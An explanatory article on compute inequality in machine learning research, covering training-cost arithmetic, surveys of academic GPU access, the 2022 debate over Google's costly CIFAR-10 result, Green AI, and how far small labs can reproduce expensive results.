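# Compute inequality in machine learning research: do results from very large training budgets matter to academic and small-lab researchers?

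## What is compute, and how unequally is it shared among researchers?

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by hand. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and researchers call both the arithmetic and the hardware that performs it *compute*. Some of the field's best-known results come from experiments that used millions of dollars' worth of compute, which only a few companies can afford, while a doctoral student at a typical university gets a handful of processors for a few days. This gap is called compute inequality. Researchers disagree about how it affects their field, and one of the sharper disagreements is over whether results that only a rich company could produce are useful to people who could never run the experiments themselves.

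The companies at the top, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train the most capable models and are known as frontier labs. They keep raising their budgets partly because of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size, training data and training compute increase.

### From arithmetic to dollars

A model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is usually trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of text through the formula, compares the predictions with the tokens that actually came next, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves them all slightly that way. A training run is the whole series of steps, from random starting values to the finished model. Pythia-1B, a small language model with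 a billion parameters that the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2023, was trained for 143,000 steps, each on 1,024 passages of about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 300 billion tokens in total.

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, training a language model like Pythia-1B takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Making predictions needs about two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections to the parameters needs about four more. Pythia-1B has a billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training run took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a more careful count of 1.9 × 10²¹.

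Most of this work happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), which were first made for video games and can do thousands of operations at once. Google also designs a similar chip, the TPU. Researchers measure the speed of these chips in FLOP per second, and usually measure a project's hardware use in GPU-hours or GPU-days, meaning one GPU running for an hour or a day. Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University collected speeds and prices for four GPUs that academics use or would like to use.

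| GPU | Memory | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Price in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (desktop) | 24 GB | 70 | $1,300, second-hand |
| A6000 (workstation) | 48 GB | 150 | $4,800 |
| A100 (data centre) | 80 GB | 310 | $19,000 |
| H100 (data centre) | 80 GB | 760 | $30,000 |

The old desktop card is about twice as fast per dollar as an H100. The extra money spent on an H100 buys memory and fast links between chips. Both matter because a training run can't start unless the model and the values tracked during training fit in memory, on one GPU or across several.

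To get from FLOP to time, one divides by speed. An A100 manages at most 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so Pythia-1B would keep it busy for 6.1 million seconds, which is about 1,700 GPU-hours or 71 GPU-days. No GPU holds its peak speed for a whole run, though, since it spends time waiting for memory and for other GPUs. The fraction of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and the full conversion is:

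GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

EleutherAI used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days, which on A100s means a utilisation of about 37%. When Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, priced companies' training runs for the research group Epoch AI, they assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training. (Khandelwal and colleagues later got the same model down to 72 GPU-days by tuning the software.)

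The last step is to multiply the GPU-hours by a price. In 2024, reserving a machine with eight A100s on Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000, or $1.85 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the original Pythia-1B run costs about $8,500. A university that buys the same machine pays less than $200,000. If the machine is in constant use for five years, the run then costs under $2,700, excluding electricity and staff.

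### Pre-training, post-training and inference

Pythia-1B's run was pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a large, general dataset. This produces a foundation model, which other people can adapt to many tasks. Post-training is further training that adapts the model, usually with less compute. The simplest kind is fine-tuning on examples of one task. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs.

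Pre-training a model can take many thousands of times more compute than fine-tuning it. Facebook's researchers pre-trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 1,000 GPUs for a day. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning RoBERTa's larger version to 85% accuracy on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another took about seven minutes on a single desktop GPU. A small lab can therefore do a lot with a model that someone else has pre-trained, if it can get access to the model. That is why open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come up so often in arguments about compute.

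At larger scale, post-training can take weeks rather than minutes. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, dedicated 1,024 H100s to Olmo 3, its open family of language models. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training alone used about 1.05 million GPU-hours, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). A researcher with four H100s would need thirty years to match that. After the first release, the institute continued with reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model produces answers and training rewards the good ones. This took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or some 113,000 GPU-hours. That is about a tenth of the compute used for pre-training, but still far more than most universities could offer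 one project.

Inference takes little compute per answer, but the total grows with the number of answers, and companies with millions of users run it continuously. Model development now uses inference too, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training text written by a model) both require vast numbers of model outputs. For Olmo 3, the institute used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate synthetic data, against 1.49 million for all the final training runs together. Frontier uses a different chip, made by AMD, so the two totals aren't directly comparable, but inference still seems to have been a substantial part of the compute used.

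### The run and the study

These prices cover only successful runs. Researchers must first choose settings, such as how far to move the parameters at each step, and they try many because nobody knows the best values in advance. Some runs crash, and in others the model learns nothing. A careful team also trains the same model several times from different random starting values, to check that a small improvement isn't luck, and removes the parts of a new method one at a time to see which ones improve the results.

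*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that training the final models took less than 4% of the compute for Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai. Architecture design and the tuning of settings took 71%, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Few developers publish such a breakdown, so Denain and Wu estimated the share for final runs at three companies by comparing each company's spending on research and development compute with the probable cost of the models it released. Final runs came to 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because some 40% of its estimated training bill is for one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model family, the share drops to about 12%. Experiments also tend to use GPUs less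 efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably somewhat smaller than their share of the spending. Even so, most of the money at all three companies went to work other than the final runs.

Smaller projects also use far more compute than a single training run would suggest. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mixture of text sources for pre-training, needed 233 GPU-hours to train one model with a billion parameters. But the method involves training thousands of tiny models first, and the comparisons required dozens of larger ones. The reported experiments took about 34,000 GPU-hours, and the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs, took about 51,000. That would keep four GPUs running continuously for nearly a year and a half.

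Conferences now ask authors to disclose whether the full project used more compute than the reported experiments. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) includes this question in its author checklist, but its answer, 1,872 H100-hours, covers only the models described in the paper. This is probably common.

### What academic researchers have

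The best-known figures on academic access to compute come from the survey in *$100K or 100 Days*. For three weeks in April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues distributed a questionnaire by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels that link universities. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions answered, about 60% of them doctoral students. The questions covered the compute one person or project could use, not what a whole department owned.

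The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. At the upper end, some had four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. The team therefore defined academic hardware as one to eight GPUs for days or, for better-off researchers, weeks. Only 10% had access to an H100, then the newest data-centre chip. Some 85% had no budget for cloud rental, which people often suggest as a way round a small cluster. The price difference largely explains this, since renting a machine costs $650,000 and buying the same one costs $200,000. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower. Some complained of queues of two or three days, and 41% could not spread a job over more than one machine. Most used their GPUs for fine-tuning, inference and training small models. Only 17% had pre-trained a model, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

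Compute also varied widely within academia. A professor at an American liberal arts college reported having only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent was looking forward to a national system with 10,000 H100s.

The survey's fifty respondents were volunteers, and even a random sample of that size would leave the 85% uncertain by about ten points either way. People who are annoyed with their cluster have more reason to respond, which would make access look worse than it is. But the form travelled through the networks of a well-known American research group, and a lecturer with no GPU and no such contacts would probably never have seen it, which would make access look better than it is. "About four GPUs" is a reasonable rough value, and the 85% is best read as "most".

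The figures are also for a single experiment. Tuning runs, failed runs and repeats have to run one after another on the same four GPUs, so a limit on the size of an experiment in practice also limits the number of attempts.

The older survey, by Lee and colleagues, is larger and covers companies. It appeared in 2023, but the answers date from July 2021, well before the boom that followed ChatGPT. The team wrote to members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP, the study of computer methods for human language), and advertised the survey on Twitter. They received 312 responses, a quarter of them from industry and none from Africa. Of the 229 people who answered an optional question about GPUs, 62% had fewer than eight. Another 15 people, or 6.6%, had more than 100 each, and together they had 85.6% of the roughly 11,200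 GPUs in the survey.

The 85.6% figure is less reliable than the 62%, which no single answer can change much. One person may report up to 3,000 GPUs, so the total behind the 85.6% can change a lot depending on whether a single such person responds, and the team warns that the sample is not representative. The survey also asked how many GPUs were available to each respondent, so two colleagues who share a cluster could both count it. The 85.6% is therefore a share of reported access and may not match the share of actual hardware.

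Contrary to the usual account, Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in compute between academia and industry as a whole. Researchers at small companies reported about as few GPUs as students did. A few outliers reported very large numbers, and the spread was widest within large companies. In 2021, at least, a job in industry did not guarantee much compute. Overall, 57% of respondents said that in the previous year a lack of compute had kept them from running experiments that mattered to one of their projects.

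An inventory, unlike a survey, doesn't depend on who chooses to respond. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users at the country's research institutions in 2024, or about one for every three people. Many of those users are scientists who never use a GPU, so machine learning researchers have more GPUs each than the average suggests. Still, the average helps explain how someone can have four GPUs for days at a time and also wait days to get them.

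### The richest university and the largest companies

Harvard's Kempner Institute offers researchers close to the best computing resources that a university can in 2026. A $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Priscilla Chan made the institute possible. Its *Kempner AI Cluster* page lists 1,144 GPUs, including 384 H100s and 424 of the newer H200s. A single large project can reserve nearly 400 of the H200s without stopping everyone else's work. *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026) quotes the institute's executive director as saying that very few universities can match this. She is not a neutral judge, but nothing in the surveys contradicts her. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 there would still occupy every H200 for more than three months.

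Ordinary users get much less. The standard limit is 16 GPUs per person and 96 per account, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Sixteen is the top of the range that Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2024, so a Kempner researcher normally has no more compute than a well-resourced academic elsewhere. Harvard may spend $25 million on a second cluster of about the same size, open to the whole university.

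The usual unit for comparing academic and company computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the peak speed of one H100. In late November 2026 the largest AI data centre by computing capacity was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and which Epoch AI estimates at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, came second with about a million. Even if each of Kempner's GPUs counted as a full H100, which overstates the speed of the older ones, Colossus 2 would be almost 1,300 times as large. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put its capital cost at $35.8 billion in August, when it was about a quarter smaller than in late November.

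These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company filings. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI says that about 80% of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and that a data centre need not be devoted to one training run. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner, and much of a site like that may be used to answer customers' questions. Because the 1,300 to one ratio is between buildings, the ratio between one Harvard researcher and one researcher at a frontier lab must be smaller, but companies don't publish the numbers needed to calculate it.

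Company and academic clusters are both growing, but the largest company sites are growing much faster. The largest single site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and that record has doubled roughly every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. Kempner's cluster had 528 GPUs from the autumn of 2023 and reached 1,144 in the spring of 2026, a little more than one doubling in two and a half years. The largest company site was therefore about 190 times the size of Kempner's cluster in September 2024, and the ratio has risen since. Spending is also growing, with OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

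No growth rate is available for the compute of researchers with four GPUs, because the 2021 and 2024 surveys asked different people different questions. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an essay for the American Computing Community Consortium, still relied on the 2024 survey in November 2026. Its nearest substitute for a growth rate is research spending of every kind at American computing departments that grant doctorates. The median rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, without adjusting for inflation. In the latest year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the bottom quarter hardly changed.

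## What is the complaint against very expensive results?

In May 2022, a user of Reddit's machine learning forum wrote that they no longer trusted papers from the top labs. Their example was *An Evolutionary Approach to Dynamic Introduction of Tasks* (2022), a Google paper by Gesmundo and Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI division. It reported 99.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test in which a model sorts small photographs into ten classes. The best earlier result from public training data was 99.40%. The training times listed in the appendix add up to 17,810 TPU core-hours. Assuming a price of $3.22 an hour, the poster estimated the cost at $57,348 and remarked that this would feed a family of four for five years.

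The argument spread to Hacker News, a forum for programmers, where commenters mixed together several complaints that don't depend on each other. Some said that a gain of 0.03 points is noise. Some said that nobody outside a rich company can check such a result, or that reviewers accept papers because of their scale. Others said the money would do more good if spent on making models cheaper.

### What Google was trying to do

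Dean replied in the thread that he and Andrea Gesmundo had wanted a system that takes on new tasks one after another and reuses what it has already learned, not a good CIFAR-10 model. Their system ended up handling 69 image-classification tasks. A network that trains on a new task usually gets worse at its old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Gesmundo and Dean avoid this by never changing anything the system has already learned. They start from one pre-trained vision model with 307 million parameters. For each new task, their program copies some layers of an existing model, the parent, and trains only the copies, leaving the other layers frozen. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. In the first stage, eight variants train side by side, the better ones become parents, and only the best one stays in the system. By the end the system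 had 13 billion parameters, but each task used only 2.3% of them.

Dean's account fits the body of the paper, where CIFAR-10 is one task among many. But the only accuracy figure in the abstract is the CIFAR-10 record, so the poster understandably judged the paper by it.

### What it cost

Dean also disputed the cost estimate. A TPUv3 chip has two cores, so the 4,949 TPUv3 core-hours were 2,474.5 chip-hours. On the newer TPUv4 chips, the two cores worked as one, so a core-hour was the same as a chip-hour. Dean then used the price of preemptible machines, which a cloud company rents out cheaply on condition that it can take them back at any time. Such machines suit research that can stop and resume.

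| Chip | Core-hours in the paper | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv3 | 4,949 | 2,474.5 | $0.60 | $1,485 |
| TPUv4 | 12,861 | 12,861 | $0.97 | $12,475 |
| Total | 17,810 | 15,335.5 | | $13,960 |

This is $202 per task across 69 tasks. The arithmetic is right, and the total is a quarter of the poster's figure. Counting cores as chips accounts for about $8,000 of the difference, and the choice of price accounts for the other $35,000 or so.

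The $202 is an average, though, and the spending was very uneven. All $1,485 of the TPUv3 spending went to the first three tasks, after which the system already scored 99.38% on CIFAR-10. The next $8,300 raised that to 99.43% and also added 33 tasks. So neither $57,000 nor $14,000 was the cost of getting a slightly better CIFAR-10 model.

Both totals use public prices, and Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* warns that what a company pays internally can differ greatly from what customers pay. The totals also leave out the work that came before the reported runs. If final runs took the same share of spending here as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, which is a guess, the project cost between $60,000 and $145,000 at Dean's prices, so the poster's total may have been about right, though the reasoning behind it was wrong.

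### Is a gain of three images real?

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. The Google model got 57 of them wrong and the previous record holder got 60 wrong, so the Google model beat the record by three images.

One source of noise is the choice of test images. If a model has an error rate *p* on images of this kind, its measured error rate on *n* of them has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.0057 × 0.9943 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.00075

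or 0.075 percentage points. On another 10,000 photographs, the same model would typically make 57 mistakes, give or take seven or eight. For the gap between two models that each face their own set of images, the standard error is larger, about 0.11 points or eleven images. Two equally good models would then differ by three images or more about four times in five.

That calculation is too harsh on Google, because both models were tested on the same photographs. Some images are hard for every model, and some may have the wrong label, so the two models probably share many of their mistakes. A paired comparison counts only the images that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there were 43 such images and the new model got 23 of them right, that would be about as convincing as 23 heads in 43 coin tosses. The best case for Google is that there were only three such images and the new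 model got them all right, but three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. The smallest result that passes the usual 5% threshold is six wins and no losses, so a three-image gap can't pass. Gesmundo and Dean compared their score with another team's published figure and gave no image-by-image comparison.

Even with pairing, results are still noisy because the same training recipe gives a slightly different model each time. In Jordan's *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), the typical standard deviation between runs is 0.14 points, and confirming a gain of 0.02 points takes about 133 runs on average. By the same formula, a gain of 0.03 points would take 59. Google's model, at 99.4%, makes a tenth as many mistakes as Jordan's networks and probably varies less from run to run. If its standard deviation were 0.05 points, eight runs would be enough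 to confirm a gain of 0.03 points.

Gesmundo and Dean have some evidence on this. At one stage they ran three copies of the system in parallel on ten tasks, which did not include CIFAR-10. On the three tasks where accuracy reached 99% or more, the standard deviation between copies was 0.04 to 0.11 points. They acknowledge that their approach rules out the standard way of measuring variance, which is to repeat experiments, because they wanted to put all their compute into a single growing system.

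The noise complaint is therefore valid for the record. As one defender replied, going from 0.60% to 0.57% cuts the errors by 5%, but that is a difference of only three images. The complaint is much weaker against the rest of the paper. Ordinary fine-tuning of a comparable pre-trained model scored 99.15% on CIFAR-10, or 85 mistakes against Google's 57, and a gap of 28 images is more than twice the standard error even without pairing. On a separate benchmark of 19 tasks, fine-tuning beat the Google system on only two. This pattern across many tasks is better evidence than a record on one, and Gesmundo and Dean would have faced less criticism if they had put it in the abstract.

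### Can anyone else check it?

Gesmundo and Dean published their code, and their datasets and starting model were already public. They also listed the finished model for release, which Dean said was waiting on two approvals when the thread appeared. Anyone with the finished model can count its mistakes on one GPU. A toy version of the experiment, with three handwritten-digit recognition tasks, runs in less than five minutes on eight TPU cores.

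A small lab can check that the model is as good as Google reported, but it can't afford to check whether the method would produce such a model again. Repeating the whole experiment on four A100s would take about 160 days, assuming each TPU did as much work as an A100, which overstates the older chips' speed. Answering the noise question would cost even more, because it takes several runs. The compute used to reach 99.43% cost about $9,800 at Dean's prices, so eight repeats would cost about $78,000.

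### Do reviewers reward scale?

Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. One commenter argued that this doesn't help when a paper describes weeks of training on a thousand TPUs, because everybody then knows the authors work at Google. The commenter also suspected that such papers are virtually certain to be accepted, but gave no acceptance figures.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, wrote that reviewers prize technical novelty, which encourages authors to credit a gain to their new idea when it came from careful tuning of settings. Tuning takes compute, so a lab with more of it can more easily make a mediocre idea look good. Their main example is a study by Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of supposed advances in language modelling were due to better tuning, and that a well-tuned design from 1997 beat them all. But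 Melis and colleagues worked at DeepMind and tried 1,500 combinations of settings to show this, an experiment beyond most university labs.

### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

One commenter demanded, "Show me one tenth the compute with a loss of 0.03." The same complaint had appeared in print three years earlier, about a different Google result. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that an automated search for a better translation model had cost $150,000 or more. The search had raised the English-to-German score by 0.1 points, to 29.7, on a scale that measures overlap with human translations. As with Dean's bill, the estimate depends heavily on the price assumed for computing. The paper's table runs from $44,000 on preemptible TPUs to $3.2 million on GPUs at the full rate.

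Strubell and colleagues also analyzed the logs of one of their own projects, which won a conference prize. Training the model once would have cost between $52 and $175 in the cloud. The whole project took 4,789 jobs and 27 years of GPU time, worth $103,000 to $350,000. They worried more about excluding researchers than about waste. Researchers with good ideas but no compute have to work on something else, while groups that already have money get more because of the work it let them do.

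A month later, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, gave the complaint its vocabulary. "Red AI" is research that gets record accuracy by using massive compute, in effect "buying" the result. Green AI produces new results without increasing the computational cost, and ideally while reducing it. The cost of a result *R* is roughly

Cost(*R*) ∝ *E* × *D* × *H*

where *E* is the cost of processing one example, *D* is the size of the training set and *H* is the number of experiments with different settings. In the Google paper *H* was large. The first stage alone trained up to 320 variants for each task.

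Extra compute brings diminishing returns. Jordan needed twenty times as much compute to reach 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as to reach 94%, and that removed only about a third of the errors. Schwartz and colleagues looked at 60 papers from three leading conferences and found that between 75% and 90% of them, depending on the conference, aimed mainly at accuracy. The sample is small, and it can't show whether reviewers prefer such papers or authors write more of them. Schwartz and colleagues called Red AI valuable but said it had become too dominant, and they asked for efficiency to count alongside accuracy.

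Their terms are still in use. *Green AI* (2025), a review of definitions, treats their definition as the standard one, and *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still organises its discussion around red and green. Google has answered the environmental half of the argument, though its answer doesn't help a student who can't afford the experiment. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, again including Dean, say that good practice can cut the energy for training by a factor of up to 100, and that machine learning had stayed below 15% of Google's energy use for three years.

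Several people in the 2022 thread replied to the post by citing *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use more compute end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge, because compute keeps getting cheaper. He argued that researchers plan as if their compute budget were fixed, although it grows over a period slightly longer than a project.

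This argument is about which methods to study, and it doesn't show that any particular experiment is worth its price today. It gives small labs a reason to read expensive papers, though, because those papers may show what will be affordable in a few years. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. By January 2026, the developer of nanochat, an open training project, reported a better score for about $73 in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The price fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Cheaper hardware explains only part of this, since many of the savings came from faster ways to train the same kind of model. On CIFAR-10, the method that held the record in 2011, with 80.5% accuracy, used 26 times as much compute as Jordan needs for 94%, so that improvement comes entirely from better algorithms. The falling prices in Sutton's argument therefore depend partly on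 the kind of work that Schwartz and colleagues wanted the field to reward, some of which one person can do with one GPU.

### Telescopes

On Hacker News, one reader compared the complaint to asking astronomers to stop using expensive telescopes. Another attributed it to jealousy, and someone replied that people can ask how a field should support research without being jealous. This person added that if a field gives all its attention to the current winners, it may neglect the people who would have made the next breakthrough.

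The comparison works for shared instruments. Some measurements need a huge apparatus, and astronomers who have never had time on the Webb space telescope still use its images. Machine learning has had instruments like this. During the Reddit argument, BigScience, a collaboration of about 900 researchers from 60 countries, was training a 176-billion-parameter language model on a public supercomputer near Paris.

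The comparison with telescopes works less well for access. Astronomers anywhere can propose an observation for Hubble or Webb, a panel chooses among the proposals, and the data usually become public within a year. Some observatories are less open, such as the Keck telescopes in Hawaii, which reserve most of their time for partner institutions. But outsiders can't apply for time on the clusters that train the frontier labs' largest models, though companies lend out some hardware, and the companies decide which results to publish.

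Expensive models can also be hard for outsiders to check. Two teams with different telescopes can check each other's observations of a star because it exists independently of them. A trained model exists only if someone trains it, so outsiders rely on the lab's report unless the lab releases the model or they can afford to train their own. Google's 69-task system, which had public code and data, was easier to check than the best models of 2026, whose parameters the companies keep private.

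## Can a small lab reproduce an expensive result?

A small lab's chances of reproducing an expensive result depend on what it tries to check. For example, it could check the score of Google's CIFAR-10 model but not the training.

### Four kinds of replication

The most literal way to check a result is to rerun the training, following the published recipe from random starting values to a finished model. This requires the original data, code and settings, and about as much compute as the original run. Only a rerun can show that the recipe produces the model, and several reruns show how much of the result was luck. If the paper gives the chosen settings, a rerun can skip the search for them, so checking a result can take far less compute than finding it did.

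A re-test measures the finished model again. The tester needs the model's parameters and enough memory to run it, or at least paid access to the model. A re-test can confirm a score or show that the model does badly on fresh questions, but it reveals little about which part of the training made the model good.

In a small-scale repeat, researchers apply the same method to a smaller model or an easier task. They need a clear description of the method. They can do many runs, so they can often measure noise better than the original researchers did. They learn whether the effect exists at their scale, but this doesn't settle whether it exists at the original scale.

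Researchers can also test a claim by working out what else it implies and checking whether that is true. Suppose a company reports that one stage of training taught its model to check its own work. An outsider can look for self-checking in the model from before that stage. Researchers have to think of such a test, and often need an intermediate version of the model to run it, but it can overturn an explanation even when every published number is correct.

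### How long would a rerun take?

After surveying academic hardware, Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to pre-train nine well-known models on it. Five were Pythia language models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The others were RoBERTa, Mamba (a language model with a different design) and two image models. The team tested each model on four types of GPU, using one, two, four and eight at a time.

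They estimated training times without training any model to the end. For each combination, their program doubled the batch size until the GPU ran out of memory, then timed three passes through the model and three parameter updates. If a training step calls for 1,024 passages and only 64 fit in memory, the GPU can process sixteen batches of 64 before it updates the parameters, which gives the same update as processing all 1,024 at once. The program then multiplied the time for one step by the number of steps in the original run. They used random tokens as input because only speed mattered. The benchmark took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

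Training had to be timed directly, because dividing a model's FLOP by the GPU's peak speed gave estimates about six times shorter than the times measured under default software settings. With those settings, Pythia-1B would take 41 days on four A100s, and the two larger Pythia models wouldn't run even on eight H100s.

The team then tried to speed things up without changing the recipe. Three of their methods have no cost for the user: compiling the model into code tuned for the GPU, swapping in faster handwritten routines for common operations, and rounding slightly inside multiplications. Three others save memory but normally take extra time:

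- Activation checkpointing discards intermediate values and recomputes them when the training step needs them.
- Sharding splits the parameters and the values tracked alongside them across several GPUs, so that each GPU no longer holds a full copy.
- Offloading moves some of these values to the computer's ordinary memory.

Saving memory can also save time, because a GPU with more free memory can process larger batches. On several GPUs this cut training time by up to 71%. But a researcher who guesses at a combination of memory-saving methods will probably slow training down, because the median combination was slower than using none. The best was 2.3 times as fast as the median, so the team timed all 22 combinations for each setup with more than one GPU. The best settings were on average 4.3 times as fast as the defaults, and they allowed every Pythia model to run on two or more GPUs of any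 type.

Training time for Pythia-1B on four A100s fell from 41 days to 18. That is 72 GPU-days, compared with 192 for the original run. Across all the models, the saving over the original runs averaged a factor of three, though newer chips account for some of that. The table gives training times in days and the price of each machine.

| Model | Two RTX 3090s ($4,000) | Four A100s ($85,000) | Four H100s ($130,000) | Eight A100s ($160,000) |
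|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 18 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Pythia-410M | 69 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Pythia-1B | 108 | 18 | 8 | 9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,040 | 71 | 31 | 35 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 7,157 | 170 | 69 | 77 |

The title *$100K or 100 Days* comes from the Pythia-1B row, where a lab can buy a $130,000 machine with H100s and wait 8 days, or a $4,000 machine with two old desktop cards and wait about 108. The cheaper machine also costs less per run if both work constantly for five years. One Pythia-1B run then costs about $600 on the H100s and, by the same arithmetic, about $240 on the desktop cards. A poor lab lacks time, and beyond a billion parameters the wait becomes impractical. The two desktop cards would need almost twenty years to train Pythia-6.9B.

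These are times for a single run that never crashes or waits in a queue. Five runs of Pythia-1B, to measure how much the result varies, would take four A100s three months. The models are also small and old. OLMo-1B, which the Allen Institute released in 2024, is about the same size as Pythia-1B but was trained on ten times as many tokens, so four A100s would need about half a year to train it. Khandelwal and colleagues could also include only models whose makers had published enough detail to copy.

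They argue that the shortage of reruns harms the field, and their example is CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that links images and text. Researchers first credited its success to its training objective, which rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption. In 2023, controlled experiments at Google, which could afford to pre-train the models for a fair comparison, showed that the objective had received too much credit.

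### What blocks replication in practice?

Compute is only one of the obstacles to reproducing a result. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) started from the 742 papers that ICML, one of the field's main conferences, chose as Spotlights in 2026. Of these, 241 had public code and weren't purely theoretical. The team drew 50 of the 241 at random and excluded 14: six mainly for missing code or other materials, four for compute requirements, and four because they depended on closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's paid service.

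A paper failed the compute test if more than half of its main experiments each needed over 100 H100 GPU-hours, or more than one machine with eight H100s. A hundred H100-hours is about a day on four H100s or two and a half days on four A100s, which is close to what a typical academic can use. Even training Pythia-1B takes about 800 H100-hours, eight times the limit.

The count of four papers over the compute limit is too low, because the team filed each paper under only one main reason. Two of the six papers with missing materials also exceeded the limit, which brings the total to six out of 50, or 12%. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%.

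The selection also excluded two thirds of the Spotlight papers before the draw. The figures don't separate those without code from those that were pure theory, so missing code may be a much bigger obstacle than six in 50 suggests. A paper with one enormous experiment and several small ones could still pass. The largest training runs were never in the pool, because frontier labs usually describe them in their own reports and don't release the code.

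The 36 remaining papers contained 1,463 measurements. Five people independently tried to reproduce each one, with help from AI coding tools. For 70% of the measurements, the published figure fell within the range predicted from their five results. In another 12.5%, the experiment ran but the numbers disagreed, and in 12.7%, missing files, incompatible software or broken code prevented the check. Limits on compute or access blocked only 4.4%, though the most expensive papers had already been removed.

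About two in five of the successful checks re-tested a released model without repeating its training. The rest followed the full procedure.

AI agents are making faulty materials easier to deal with. Working from the released code, they reproduced 76% of the measurements that the humans had matched. That rose to 93% when another agent first repaired the code and wrote instructions, which cost about $140 per paper in AI model fees. Agents can replace much of the labour in a rerun, but they need the same hardware that a human would. Here they had eight H100s for up to 24 hours per paper, which is more than most academics can get.

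### Secrecy

Even a lab with enough money can't exactly reproduce a result if the training details are secret. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, with a paper explaining the method. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* that the company did not release the training data or the settings for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Without these, even a lab with ten thousand GPUs couldn't have repeated the run exactly.

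The first version of the paper omitted even the training cost. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that gave the figure as $294,000, as CTV News reported in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds that this came on top of about $6 million for the base model, the pre-trained model R1 started from. Peer review may have helped bring out the cost, but most company reports never go through it, and many academic papers also leave out their hardware.

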